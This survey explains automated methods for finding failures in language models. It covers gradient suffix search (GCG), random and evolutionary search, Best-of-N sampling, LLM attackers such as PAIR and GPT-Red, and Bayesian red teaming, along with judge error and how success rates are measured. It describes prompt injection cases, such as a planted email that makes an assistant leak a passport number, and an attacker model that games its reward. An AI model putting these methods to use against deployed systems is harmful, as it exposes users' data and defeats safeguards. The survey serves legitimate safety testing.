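# Search Algorithms and Language-Model Attackers for Finding Failures in AI Models

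## What automated failure search is

Automated failure search means having a program write test inputs for an AI model, running the model on them, and picking out the replies that count as harmful. Developers do this before they release a model and, increasingly, during training. Much of the literature calls it automated red teaming, after the security exercise in which one team plays the enemy. People still do this work by hand, but they are slow and expensive. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gave the cost of human test writers as a reason to automate, and OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) gave much the same reason.

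Automated failure search uses a program to look for inputs that make a model fail, within a fixed compute budget. The program can be an optimisation algorithm, which changes a string a piece at a time and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to failing. It can also be a second language model, which writes attacks in ordinary prose, either from instructions alone or after training that rewarded successful attacks. Many recent systems combine the two. The methods share most of their components and differ mainly in what proposes the next input and in whether anything learned on one test goal helps with the next.

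### The parts of a test

An operator might instruct a gardening assistant never to print the word "marigold". The assistant is the target, the model or system being tested. The attacker, which can be an algorithm, a language model or a person, proposes inputs to the target. A judge decides whether each reply counts as a failure. In this example, the judge can be one line of code that checks for the word. No single word identifies every offensive or dangerous reply, so testers judge those with a trained classifier or another language model, both of which make mistakes.

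If a user types something that gets the assistant to print "marigold", that is a jailbreak, because the user's own input made the model break its rules. Now suppose the user asks for a summary of an email, and the sender has included a line telling the assistant to print the word. If the assistant does so, the sender has succeeded with a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in data that a model reads. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, in which the user works against the model's designer, from prompt injections, in which an outsider works against the user. Real tests follow the same pattern with more at stake. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a test in which the user has mentioned a passport or social security number earlier in the conversation, and the attacker writes an email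 meant to make the assistant send it on.

Attack success rate (ASR), usually the main result reported, can mean either the share of goals achieved or the share of attempts that succeed, and the two can differ widely. If an attacker gets 50 attempts at each of 100 goals and succeeds exactly once on 60 of them, its ASR is 60% by goals and 1.2% by attempts. Researchers usually report ASR by goals for automated attacks. Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest for human attackers and reported ASR by attempts. Contestants beat every challenge, but in one challenge at most 2.4% of submissions succeeded against any of the six defended models.

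The query budget, the number of times the attacker may run the target, varies widely. One well-known algorithm takes 500 steps with 512 runs at each, or 256,000 runs, to optimise a suffix of 20 tokens (the words and word fragments that models process). The attacker in *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) needs about ten runs per goal after its preparation. The compute needed for each run also varies. When the target is an agent that reads files and calls tools, every attempt requires a full agent run, so *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) compares attackers at equal compute instead of equal numbers of attempts.

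The attacker's access to the target model limits which algorithms it can run. With white-box access, the attacker can read the weights and compute gradients, which estimate how a small change to each part of the input would change the output. With grey-box access, it gets only the probabilities that the target assigns to possible next tokens. With black-box access, it gets only the output text. A developer testing its own model can grant any of these, while an outside evaluator usually has only black-box access. The labels are not standard. For example, Nasr and colleagues call the middle level black-box access with logits, and Wang and colleagues use "grey-box" for seeing an agent's intermediate steps.

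### One loop, run twice

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences with four kinds of attacker: gradient methods, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), evolutionary search, and more than 500 people competing for prizes. They describe all four as following the same loop. The attacker proposes inputs, runs the target on them, scores each by how close it came to the goal, and selects the promising ones. It then updates whatever produces the next proposals, which may be a string, a pool of candidates, a prompt or a model's weights, and repeats the process.

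An attacker could run the loop on the gardening assistant with random token changes, much like a procedure Google runs called beam search. The first input asks for the word "marigold". The target declines, but with grey-box access the attacker can see that a reply containing the word had a probability of, say, 0.1%.

1. Propose: add a few random tokens to the end of the request.
2. Score: run the target again and read off the new probability.
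3. Select: if it has risen to 0.3%, keep the tokens, and if it has fallen, drop them.
4. Update: make the surviving string the new starting point.

If enough rounds raise the word's probability, the target eventually prints it in answer to a request that ends in gibberish. The algorithm needs that probability, but no information about marigolds or why the gibberish works. With text alone, the score is 0 or 1, and it is 0 for nearly every attempt, so a slightly better string usually gets the same score as a slightly worse one. Nasr and colleagues note that a yes-or-no score like this turns the optimisation into little more than random guessing.

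A language model can also carry out the propose step in a search that has no access to probabilities. This attacker model receives the goal and a record of earlier attempts, and writes a new request, perhaps a question to which "marigold" is the natural answer. Suppose the target describes an orange garden flower but doesn't name it. Code that looks for the word would score this reply zero, the same as a flat refusal. A critic, which is another language model that grades attempts from 1 to 10, might give the reply a 6 and the refusal a 1. The selection step keeps the attempts with better grades, and the update step pastes them, with the target's replies and the grades, into the attacker's next prompt. The attacker might then propose a crossword clue.

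In this second run, the wording of the replies guides the search, as the probability did in the first. A language model can use the reason given in a refusal to write its next attempt, but a random token generator cannot. However, as Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) point out in *TROPT*, this kind of attacker can reach only inputs that the proposing model would itself produce. Random changes are not limited in this way, and they lead to strings that nobody would write.

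If the operator forbids a second word, "dahlia", the random search starts again from the plain request. The language-model attacker does too, unless someone has kept notes on what worked for "marigold" or trained the attacker on it.

### Two early papers

Attacks written by language models go back to work by Perez and colleagues at DeepMind. They used Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, to write questions for a chatbot that was also built on Gopher. From a one-line prompt it produced half a million questions, and a classifier marked 3.7% of the chatbot's replies as offensive, a total of 18,444 failures. The team then tried to raise that rate by putting failures into the prompt as examples, by fine-tuning the attacker on them, and finally by using reinforcement learning with the classifier's output as the reward. Reinforcement learning pushed the rate above 40% but made the questions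 less varied, and 78% of them contained the word "invisible", typically asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. This narrowing to a few repeated strategies is called mode collapse, where a strategy is the way an attack works rather than its wording. *Active Attacks* (2025) explains that mode collapse happens because a reward for success alone drives the attacker to exploit the few kinds of input that earn the most.

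Perez and colleagues wanted questions in ordinary language because they were looking for failures that users might encounter. They contrasted their method with gradient-based search, which at the time mostly produced nonsense strings.

A year later, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the algorithm behind the figure of 256,000 runs. GCG attaches a nonsense suffix to a forbidden request, uses gradients to shortlist token swaps at every position in the suffix, tries a random batch of those swaps, and keeps the one that most raises the probability that the reply opens by agreeing. An older method, AutoPrompt, did nearly the same but considered swaps at only one position per step. Considering every position greatly improved the results. On Vicuna, an open model of the time, GCG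 produced a specified harmful string in 88% of cases, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt.

Zou and colleagues then optimised a single suffix over many requests and several open models at once, and it also worked on commercial chatbots whose weights they had never seen. It succeeded on up to 84% of test goals against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 2.1% against Claude. These figures are for 2023 models and are no guide to current ones. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues still judged gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommended methods that work on the text directly. Work on gradient attacks has continued, however. Ben-Tov and Sharif's toolkit collects more than 15 discrete search algorithms, which optimise a string by changing tokens or words, and several of them descend from GCG.

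### From pure search to trained attacker

Search methods differ in how much preparation they need, and GCG and random token search need none. They generate candidates by swapping or adding tokens. The most they reuse from one goal to another is a string, such as Zou and colleagues' shared suffix.

Methods a little further along use an off-the-shelf language model for the propose step. The best known are PAIR and TAP, both from 2023. PAIR is close to the second marigold run, with one model rewriting its attack based on each reply. TAP follows several lines of attack as a tree and prunes the weak branches. Both start from scratch on every goal.

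In hybrid search, an algorithm selects past attempts and a language model uses them to write new ones. In Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary attack, the algorithm keeps a database of past attempts and picks some to show to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which writes eight new candidates per round. The database holds the best attempt of each of many kinds, an idea from quality-diversity search. They also tried a simpler evolutionary algorithm, and they doubt that the choice between such algorithms much affects how well the attack works. If they are right, most of the attack's strength comes from the model that writes the candidates and the feedback it gets.

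A search can evolve a program that generates attacks instead of a prompt. In *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026), a coding agent edits the whole program, and a fixed test harness scores the program's output. *Learning to Coordinate* (2026) lists other systems that optimise the testing procedure itself. A program that generates attacks can serve many goals, so improvements to it remain useful when the goal changes.

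Other attackers store what they learn as text. PIMiner, a prompt-injection system by Wang and colleagues, starts with an empty library of strategies. For each goal, a language model picks the few entries that look relevant. The attacker uses these along with a summary of recent attempts on the same target and its history on that goal. After each batch, another model reviews the results. It may use a success to add an example to a known strategy, widen the range of cases the strategy covers, or start a new entry, and it records repeated failures as limits. No weights change, and a person can read everything the system has learned.

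Wang and colleagues argue that memory is what separates search from the stronger trained attackers, since PAIR and TAP retain nothing between goals. That is plausible, but trained attackers also use tens of thousands of runs against the target before the test begins. An attacker's knowledge also doesn't have to come from its own experience. Damianakis and Psounis give their attacker a published catalogue of 132 ways to construct an injection. For each goal, it goes through the catalogue, then revises the attempts that failed, but it learns nothing from its successes.

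At the far end of the scale, training changes the attacker's weights. A search looks for a string *t* that makes the target fail, usually on one goal, whereas training looks for weights *θ* such that the strings the attacker writes score well on average over many goals. Most of the work is done during training, and the trained attacker can then be reused on every later goal. A training loop can also contain a search loop. In the reinforcement-learning attack of Nasr and colleagues, the attacker model gets five rounds at a goal and reads the target's output and the score after each. The training algorithm compares many such sessions, 32 for each test case, and adjusts the weights.

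The largest attacker of this kind is GPT-Red (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI trained it with compute on the scale of the company's largest reinforcement-learning runs and used its attacks in training GPT-5.6. Earlier trained attackers often did poorly against targets they had not faced in training. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-Red against a varied population of models that were learning to resist it, so that it would look for each target's particular weaknesses.

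GPT-Red still searches. It can run the target as a tool mid-attempt, edit its attack after seeing the result, branch into variants, and write code that fills in templates. Wallace and colleagues regard GCG-style optimisation as distinct from their approach and complementary to it.

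## Defining the failure and scoring each attempt

Random token search and GPT-Red are very different methods, but both keep whatever raises a score, so a bad score steers both in the wrong direction. Scoring an attempt first requires deciding what counts as a failure. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) separates the definition of the bad behaviour from the judge that applies it, and either can be wrong.

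Failures that consist of an action are the easiest to define. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's tests of whether a planted email or calendar invitation can make Gemini leak private information such as a passport number. An attack succeeds only if Gemini calls the function that would send the data, with the number in the right field, and code can check this. If Gemini only prints the text of the call, the attack fails because no data leaves the account.

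Harmful text is much harder to define. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests that a published test set listed as violations of OpenAI's rules on political activity. They concluded that a helpful answer would clearly break the rules in one case, might break them in seven, and would not in two. Several of the requests only ask whether the model can do something, and answering yes is not campaigning. An earlier study used these requests when it reported attack success above 80% for political activity on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

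Researchers also disagree about whether a harmful reply has to be of any use. The human labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) marked a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even when its instructions would not work. StrongREJECT, a published set of scoring instructions, requires more. A judge model rates how specific the reply is (*s*) and how convincing (*c*), each from 1 to 5, and sets *r* to 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The score runs from 0 to 1:

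score = (1 − *r*) × (*s* + *c* − 2) / 8

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) count a reply as a successful attack if it scores above 0.5, which requires the two ratings to total at least 7 out of 10. An eager but useless reply can therefore count as a successful attack in one study but not in another.

### What an attacker can learn from a failed attempt

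As the marigold example showed, a yes-or-no score is the same for every failed attempt. If one random change in 10,000 would break the target, a search using this score needs 10,000 attempts on average, and after 9,000 failures it still needs another 10,000 on average. Shi and colleagues try each attack on a batch of conversations and score it by the fraction in which it works. A search can then rank an attack that works in three of 50 conversations above one that works in only one. But every attack that has never worked still scores zero.

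Training has the same problem. The reinforcement-learning attacker of Nasr and colleagues learns by comparing the scores of sessions on the same test case, so it would learn nothing from a case where every session scored zero.

With grey-box access, an attacker can use the probability of the wanted response as its score. This works well for one word, like "marigold", but a function call may run to dozens of tokens. In one of their attacks, Shi and colleagues took the average log-probability of the tokens in the wanted call and subtracted the same average for a refusal, but found that this score predicted success poorly. For example, if the first token of a 40-token call has a probability of 0.01% and each of the others 99%, the average log-probability corresponds to about 79% per token, yet the target would produce the call only about once in 15,000 tries. Adding the log-probabilities instead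 of averaging them favours short strings. Both methods also penalise a call that differs from the expected text only in its spacing or quotation marks, though such a call would still leak the data. The team tried several variants, but none made the search noticeably more efficient.

Nasr and colleagues also found log-probability unhelpful for their evolutionary search. But they used a closely related measure to reward their trained attacker, and Google's beam search uses probabilities too. So the signal can work, but a developer should check that it correlates with success on their task.

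A graded judge score can be computed from the target's text alone. The original TAP, a tree search for jailbreaks, has a language model grade each reply and keeps the attacks with the best grades. Shi and colleagues adapted TAP to prompt injection and found that the grader had difficulty ranking the replies. Gemini would often write the right function call but put "PLACEHOLDER" where a passport number should have gone, and the team could not tell whether an attack that produced this was worth developing.

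Their remedy was to measure the edit distance between Gemini's reply and the function call they wanted, which is the number of small changes needed to turn one string into the other. A call with the wrong contents is closer than an unrelated reply, so the search keeps the attack that produced it. The search can therefore measure progress without access to probabilities. However, this method requires knowing the wanted output almost word for word, and a tester looking for any offensive reply doesn't have a specific output to compare against.

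Nasr and colleagues used a critic model that graded each attempt from 1 to 10, like the critic in the marigold example, but also wrote comments on what the target did. The model that wrote the next attack received those comments. When a separate detector screened the inputs, the attacker also received the detector's verdict and confidence, so it had a signal of whether it was getting closer to evading it.

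The critic graded the same kind of task on which Shi and colleagues had found model grading unhelpful. A stronger grader might explain the difference, or the critic's comments might matter more than its score. Neither paper directly compares a critic with edit distance.

### Exploiting a faulty score

Even when a score rises smoothly, a search can increase it without finding a real failure, a problem researchers call reward hacking. Nasr and colleagues saw this when they attacked StruQ, a defence that trains a model to ignore instructions hidden in data. The attacker had to make the model output a particular term, and its reward rose with the probability of that term. It could choose both the term and the text around it, and it soon learned to repeat one string many times. Language models tend to continue a repetition, so this raised the score but revealed nothing about the defence.

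An attack's score reflects both how good the attack is and the scorer's error. A search that keeps the highest-scoring of thousands of candidates will keep some good attacks and some that the scorer has overrated, even if the attacker doesn't intend to fool the scorer. If good attacks are rare, most of what the search keeps may be overrated.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* has evidence of this from Best-of-N, an attack that does no learning. It makes random character changes to a request, up to 10,000 times in this study, and keeps the reply that a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest ASR of any attack according to the judge. But it came last when the researchers multiplied each attack's ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that people also considered harmful. They also followed several attacks as they progressed and found no clear rise in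 human ratings of the replies' harmfulness.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend a final judge that played no part in guiding the attack, but acknowledge that their own study falls short of this. Qwen3-30B wrote one set of attacks, based on persuasion, and guided another, PAIR, before serving as a final judge of both. It did not consistently favour the attacks it had helped produce. It judged the persuasion attacks successful on 52.7% of goals, compared with 6.7% for a separate classifier, but judged PAIR successful on only 21%, compared with the classifier's 46%. A separate judge removes one source of error but can still make other mistakes. Nasr and colleagues went further and checked all their successful attacks by hand.

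### Judge error over hundreds of attempts

A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in a hundred sounds reliable, but a search gives it hundreds of chances to be wrong. Nasr and colleagues allowed their evolutionary search 800 runs of the target per scenario. Suppose a target resists all 800 attempts and the judge's errors are independent. The probability of at least one false success is

1 − 0.99^800 ≈ 0.9997

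or about 99.97%, and the expected number of false successes is eight. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the probability is still 55%. To bring it below 5%, the judge would have to err less than once in about 15,600 replies. False successes can also hide real ones. A search that stops at its first success would stop after about 100 attempts on average, with most of its budget unspent.

Real errors cluster on certain requests. Plain refusals are easy to judge, but some requests draw replies that a judge repeatedly misreads. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports an audit of the 20 prompts on which its target was hardest to break. The main judge had counted about 1.4% of the replies to these prompts as successes, and almost all of those were false. In the same study, a second judge rescored 12 million replies from a small Qwen model to 400 prompts. It found at least one harmful reply to all but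 2 of the prompts. When both judges had to agree that a reply was harmful, 23 prompts had none.

The worst results for judges come from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which collected human labels for 6,642 replies. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four published judges did little better than chance. However, the researchers labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged, which left out the easy refusals, so the result doesn't measure a judge's accuracy over a whole search. It does suggest that a second judge is poor at separating the first judge's correct flags from its mistaken ones. On some kinds of request the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, so taking a vote among them won't fix the problem.

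Calling the same judge several times reduces random errors. A judge model that samples its answers can give different verdicts on the same reply, so *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes counting a success only if every one of several calls returns "harmful". If each call had an independent 1% chance of error, requiring three calls to agree would cut the chance of at least one false success over 800 attempts from 99.97% to 0.08%. But if the judge consistently labels one harmless reply in a thousand "harmful", that chance remains at least 55% however many calls the tester makes. The rule also discards real successes, because a judge that recognises a harmful reply 90% of the time will do so three times in a row only 73% of the time.

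Running the attack again is a better check, because it produces new replies. Over 20 reruns, a judge with a 1% error rate would flag a useless attack 0.2 times on average, and an attack that works half the time about ten times. Shi and colleagues do this by testing finished attacks on 500 conversations that the search never used. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies for each goal instead of stopping at one. If 30% of flagged replies are harmful and the errors are independent, there is a 30% chance that a single flagged reply is harmful and an 83% chance that at least one of five is. But if the judge misclassifies every reply of a certain type, rerunning the attack repeats the mistake, so someone has to read the replies.

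### Success per attempt and success on any attempt

Genuine failures accumulate in the same way. If each independent attempt at an attack succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *K* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. For *p* = 1%, this probability is 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 392.

Chouldechova and colleagues critiqued a published comparison that reported 89% success for its own method, which varies the settings for sampling the target's replies, and 31% for GCG. The first method could pick the best of 392 replies per goal, while GCG had only one. Both figures may be accurate, but the 89% measures success on any of many attempts, which matters when an attacker can keep trying. The 31% measures success on one attempt, which is closer to the risk from a single request.

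Sampling settings can change one of these figures without changing the other. Chouldechova and colleagues raised the temperature, which makes a model's replies more random, and found that the success rate per attempt mostly stayed near 20% while the rate of success in at least one of 49 attempts rose. For example, if attempts at one goal succeed 40% of the time and attempts at another never do, the average is 20%, and 49 attempts at each will almost certainly achieve only the first goal. If a higher temperature changes both rates to 20%, the average is the same, but 49 attempts at each will almost certainly achieve both goals.

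An attacker may get a harmful reply just by sending the same request many times. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests, unaltered, to Llama 2, an open model from 2023. With one reply per request, none of their three judges counted a success. With 100 replies per request, the StrongREJECT-style judge counted a success on half the requests, while one of the researchers, reading informally, estimated about 42%. Chouldechova and colleagues got 83% on a different set of requests with 50 replies each at a high temperature. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, although with a different judge. Anyone who claims that an attack works should therefore show that it succeeds more often than plain repetition with the same number of attempts.

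### Comparing published figures

Even with equal budgets, judge error can make equally safe models look different. Let *α* be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless replies that it flags. For one attempt per goal, Chouldechova and colleagues give

expected ASR = TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*)

Suppose two models both fail on half of all goals, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. If the judge catches 90% of the first model's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless replies, the reported ASR is 60%. If it catches 76% of the second model's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless replies, the reported ASR is 46%. The results differ because the judge mostly flags harmless replies by mistake on the first model and mostly misses failures on the second. A tester who has measured both rates on hand-labelled replies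 can solve the equation for *α*, but needs separate rates for each target and each kind of attack.

The choice of judge can reverse which model appears more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that, under a rule-based judge, succeeded on 24% of goals against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under a ChatGPT judge, the success rates were 64% and 36%, respectively.

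The measured success rate also depends on the attack's settings. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran PAIR in nine configurations, combining three published instruction templates with one, two or three rounds of revision. Different configurations broke the target on different goals, so the share of goals on which at least one configuration succeeded was well above the best single configuration's share.

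| What changed | Attack and target | Reported ASR, by goals | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Translation into less common languages, three open models | 96.0% by keyword matching, 2.7% by StrongREJECT-style judge | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Number and arrangement of attempts | Repeated rewriting, Vicuna | 64% with five parallel searches, 16% with one | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Attack settings | PAIR, Mistral-7B | 39.7% on average, 69% at best, 88% for any of the nine | Maple and colleagues |

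The gap in the translation results arises because keyword matching counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's replies and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English.

A published attack success rate (ASR) is hard to interpret without knowing the judge, the number of attempts and the settings used. Nasr and colleagues tested each of their 12 defences on the benchmark its designers had used, and they warn against ranking the defences by the results. Their figures do support comparing the ASR that a defence's designers reported with the ASR that a stronger attacker achieved against it.

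## Searching over text with an optimisation algorithm

Once a tester has a score, an optimisation algorithm can look for text that improves it. The main algorithms differ in how they propose changes, which ones they keep and how much access to the target they need.

### The objective

Ben-Tov and Sharif write the problem in a form that covers most of these algorithms. The attacker looks for the string *t* with the lowest total loss over one or more test inputs:

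*t*\* = argmin over *t* in *T* of Σᵢ *L*(*M*(*pᵢ* ⊕ *t* ⊕ *sᵢ*), *yᵢ*)

*M* is the target, *pᵢ* and *sᵢ* are the fixed text before and after the string, and ⊕ joins pieces of text. *yᵢ* is the desired output, and *L* measures how far the target is from producing it. *T* is the set of allowed strings, for example all strings of 20 tokens. The search can pursue one goal with a single input, or look for one string that works on many inputs.

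For jailbreaks, the usual loss comes from Zou and colleagues. It is the negative log-probability of a chosen opening *y*₁…*y_H*, in which the target agrees to the request and restates it:

*L* = −Σⱼ log *p*(*yⱼ* | input, *y*₁…*yⱼ*₋₁)

The search scores only the opening of the model's answer because a harmful answer can take many forms, and a model that has begun by agreeing usually continues. The target opening also restates the request, because a string that merely changed the subject could make an agreeing first word likely too.

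The target model may still rarely use a given stock opening. On Gemma 3, an open Google model, Ben-Tov and Sharif replaced the stock opening with a reply from a jailbroken version of the same model. The median success of the resulting strings on new requests rose more than 1.5-fold, while changes to the loss function did not consistently help.

| Algorithm | How it proposes | What it keeps | Least access it needs |
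|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided coordinate search | Swaps one token, from a shortlist based on gradients | The best string in each batch | White-box |
| Random search | Replaces a few neighbouring tokens at random | The change, if the score improves | Grey-box |
| Beam search | Adds one token to each of several partial strings | The best few longer strings | Grey-box |
| Repeated sampling | Makes new random changes to the original request | The first success | Black-box |
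| Evolutionary search | Recombines and mutates a population of strings | The higher-scoring strings | Black-box, with a graded judge |

### What gradients cost and what they add

Vicuna and Llama 2 have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a 20-token suffix allows about 640,000 single-token swaps. Scoring all of them at every step would take far too much computation. GCG, the gradient-guided algorithm of Zou and colleagues, computes one gradient that estimates the effect of every swap. It shortlists the 256 most promising tokens at each position, or 5,120 swaps, and draws 512 of them at random. It then runs the target model on those 512 and adopts the one with the lowest loss. This exact check is necessary because the gradient estimate is reliable only for very small changes, and replacing a token is a large one. GCG adopts the best string in the batch even if it is worse than the current one,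 so the loss sometimes rises.

Over 500 steps, this adds up to the 256,000 evaluations mentioned earlier, plus 500 gradient computations. Each evaluation takes less computation than generating a full reply, because the target only assigns probabilities to a fixed opening. Even so, attacking 100 goals separately would take 25.6 million evaluations. Finding a shared suffix takes more computation, since the algorithm scores each candidate on several requests, but an attacker can then reuse it for any number of goals. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, a suffix optimised over 25 requests worked on 88% of those requests and on 84% of 100 others.

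Optimising a suffix for longer can make it less effective on other models. When Zou and colleagues tested their suffixes on models not used in the search, the success rate rose during the first half of the run and then fell, although the loss on the original models kept improving. A tester who wants suffixes that work on other models should therefore save some from earlier in the run.

Ben-Tov and Sharif measured how much the gradient contributes. They ran 14 algorithms on four open models, the newest of them Gemma 4, and limited each run to roughly the compute of one original GCG run. They ranked the algorithms by the lowest loss each reached. PAL, a GCG variant that samples its candidates slightly differently, had an average rank of about 3, and GCG about 4.5. RAL, which is PAL with random numbers in place of the gradient, had an average rank of about 5. Gaps smaller than about 1.5 places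 could be due to chance. The gradient therefore helps PAL, but a gradient-free search with good sampling performs about as well as GCG. The rankings by loss and by jailbreak success had a correlation of 0.90.

### Searching without gradients

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, used much the same random search as in the marigold example. It starts from a 25-token suffix, changes a few neighbouring tokens at a time and scores each change by the probability that the reply's first word signals agreement. It runs for up to 10,000 iterations, about 4% of GCG's evaluations, with up to ten restarts, though one run is usually enough. To reduce evaluations further, the search on a hard request starts from a suffix that worked on an easier one.

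They reported success on all 50 test requests against GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and several other models, with GPT-4 as judge. Random search explains only part of this result. They also wrapped every request in a handwritten template, which alone succeeded on every request against GPT-3.5 Turbo. Ben-Tov and Sharif tried the same template on Gemma 3 and attributed most of the attack's success to it. The template may also explain why scoring a single word was enough, since it already specifies how the reply should continue.

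Claude's interface did not expose the probabilities that this search needs, so Andriushchenko and colleagues had to use other attacks there.

Beam search builds a string from left to right. The version in *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (2024) draws possible next tokens from a language model's predictions, scores the extended strings, and keeps the best few for the next step. The paper reports that this version runs 25 to 65 times faster than gradient-based attacks. Because the tokens come from a model's predictions, the strings tend to read more like ordinary text. However, the algorithm never changes earlier tokens. Beam-search variants ranked near the bottom in Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison, although some of them stopped after using less than a tenth of the compute they were allowed.

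Evolutionary search scores a population of strings in each generation, joins pieces of the better ones, and makes a few random changes. A population of 20 over 100 generations takes 2,000 runs of the target model. Andriushchenko and colleagues mention two examples from 2023. One used no gradients and looked for prompts that worked on many requests, and the other recombined sentence fragments into readable jailbreaks. Joining pieces helps only if a fragment useful in one string is also useful in another, which seems more likely for sentences than for gibberish.

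### Repeated sampling

The Best-of-N attack comes from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024). It randomly scrambles letters, changes capitalisation and alters characters in a request. With 10,000 samples per request, it succeeded on 89% of requests against GPT-4o and 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both rates reflect human review of the flagged replies. With 100 samples, it succeeded on 50% of requests against GPT-4o, at a cost of $9.

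Best-of-N's success depends on altering the request as well as on sending it repeatedly. At 500 samples, it succeeded on 56% of requests against GPT-4o, 22 times the rate for resending the unaltered request. But when the researchers resent a successful prompt, it produced a harmful reply only about 20% of the time. Many of the method's successes therefore depend partly on chance, even though the altered prompt makes failure more likely.

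A tester who has stored *M* replies for each goal can estimate success for any smaller budget *N* without further runs. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) gives the formula, in which *k* is the number of successes among the *M* replies to a goal and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*:

ASR(*N*) = average over goals of [1 − C(*M* − *k*, *N*) / C(*M*, *N*)]

If two of 100 stored attempts at a goal succeeded, an attacker with ten attempts has an estimated 19% chance of at least one success. This estimate applies to a real attacker only if the stored attempts differ. If the attacker sends the same string every time and the target always gives the same reply, 100 attempts provide no more information than one.

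Predicting success for larger budgets is harder. Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve −log(ASR) = *aN*^(−*b*) to the first 1,000 samples and predicted the text results at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. A curve like this can arise from a mixture of easy and hard goals. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success on half the goals and a 0.01% chance on the other half. The ASR by goals is then 32% after 100 attempts, 55% after 1,000 and 82% after 10,000. The chance of success on each goal approaches 100% exponentially, but the average rises more slowly because the hard goals take many more attempts.

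*Escaping Alignment* disputes that the curve is a clean power law. Other researchers had reported that it turns exponential at large *N*, and the paper suggests that this change is due to the small number of prompts in the test sets. In a finite set, only the hardest prompts eventually remain, and they determine how fast the curve changes. A forecast far beyond the tested budget therefore depends on goals that the attacker has rarely or never achieved.

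### Bayesian red teaming

All the algorithms so far run the target on every candidate they score. If each run takes a lot of time or money, it can help to predict the score first. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) made the early direct case for this in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*. They aimed to find as many varied failures as possible within a fixed number of runs, usually 20,000.

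The method begins with a pool of ordinary messages, such as a million questions generated by the language model Bloom or 116,000 lines from ConvAI2, a set of human conversations. A classifier scores each exchange from −1 to 1, and anything above 0 counts as a failure. The algorithm tries 50 random messages and then fits a surrogate model to the resulting scores.

The surrogate is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a score for every untested message and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. Its inputs are sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that place messages with similar meanings close together. If a question about neighbours draws an offensive reply, the surrogate raises its predictions for similar questions and becomes more certain about them.

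To choose the next query *u*, the algorithm combines the score with a penalty for repetition:

*L*(*u*) = *R*(*u*) − *λ* × SelfBLEU(*u* together with the failures found so far)

*R* is the classifier's score for the exchange. Self-BLEU measures how many words and word pairs a set of texts has in common. If the failures become too similar, the algorithm raises the weight *λ* by 1%, and if they are more varied than necessary, it lowers *λ* again. It then picks messages with a high expected improvement:

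EI(*u*) = E[max(*L*(*u*) − *L*⁺, 0)]

*L*⁺ is the best score so far, capped at 0. Without the cap, the search would favour messages likely to be worse failures than any already found, even though the aim is to find many failures.

Expected improvement can favour a message with a lower predicted score if the prediction is more uncertain. Suppose *L*⁺ is 0 and there is no diversity penalty. The surrogate predicts −0.1 for one message, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and −0.3 for another, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second message has the safer prediction, but the algorithm chooses it because its expected improvement is 0.084, compared with 0.008 for the first. In practice, the algorithm picks ten messages at a time and varies them so that they don't all test the same idea.

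A second version also edits the messages, replacing up to three words with alternatives from a small language model. One surrogate picks a message worth editing, and another picks the edits.

The two language-model baselines followed the prompted and fine-tuned attackers of Perez and colleagues. Both needed failures to learn from, so they first collected the target's reply to every message in the pool. As a result, they used 1,020,000 runs on the Bloom pool, while the Bayesian method used 20,000. The results below are for BlenderBot-3B, a chatbot with about three billion parameters.

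| Method | ASR by attempts, Bloom pool | ASR by attempts, ConvAI2 pool | Self-BLEU, Bloom pool (lower is more varied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.8% | 1.1% | 51.6 |
| Bayesian, choosing only | 10.3% | 4.3% | 50.8 |
| Prompted language model (OPT-1.3B) | 7.4% | 13.1% | 49.6 |
| Fine-tuned language model (OPT-1.3B) | 12.0% | 16.4% | 58.9 |
| Bayesian, with edits | 39.1% | 44.0% | 48.6 |

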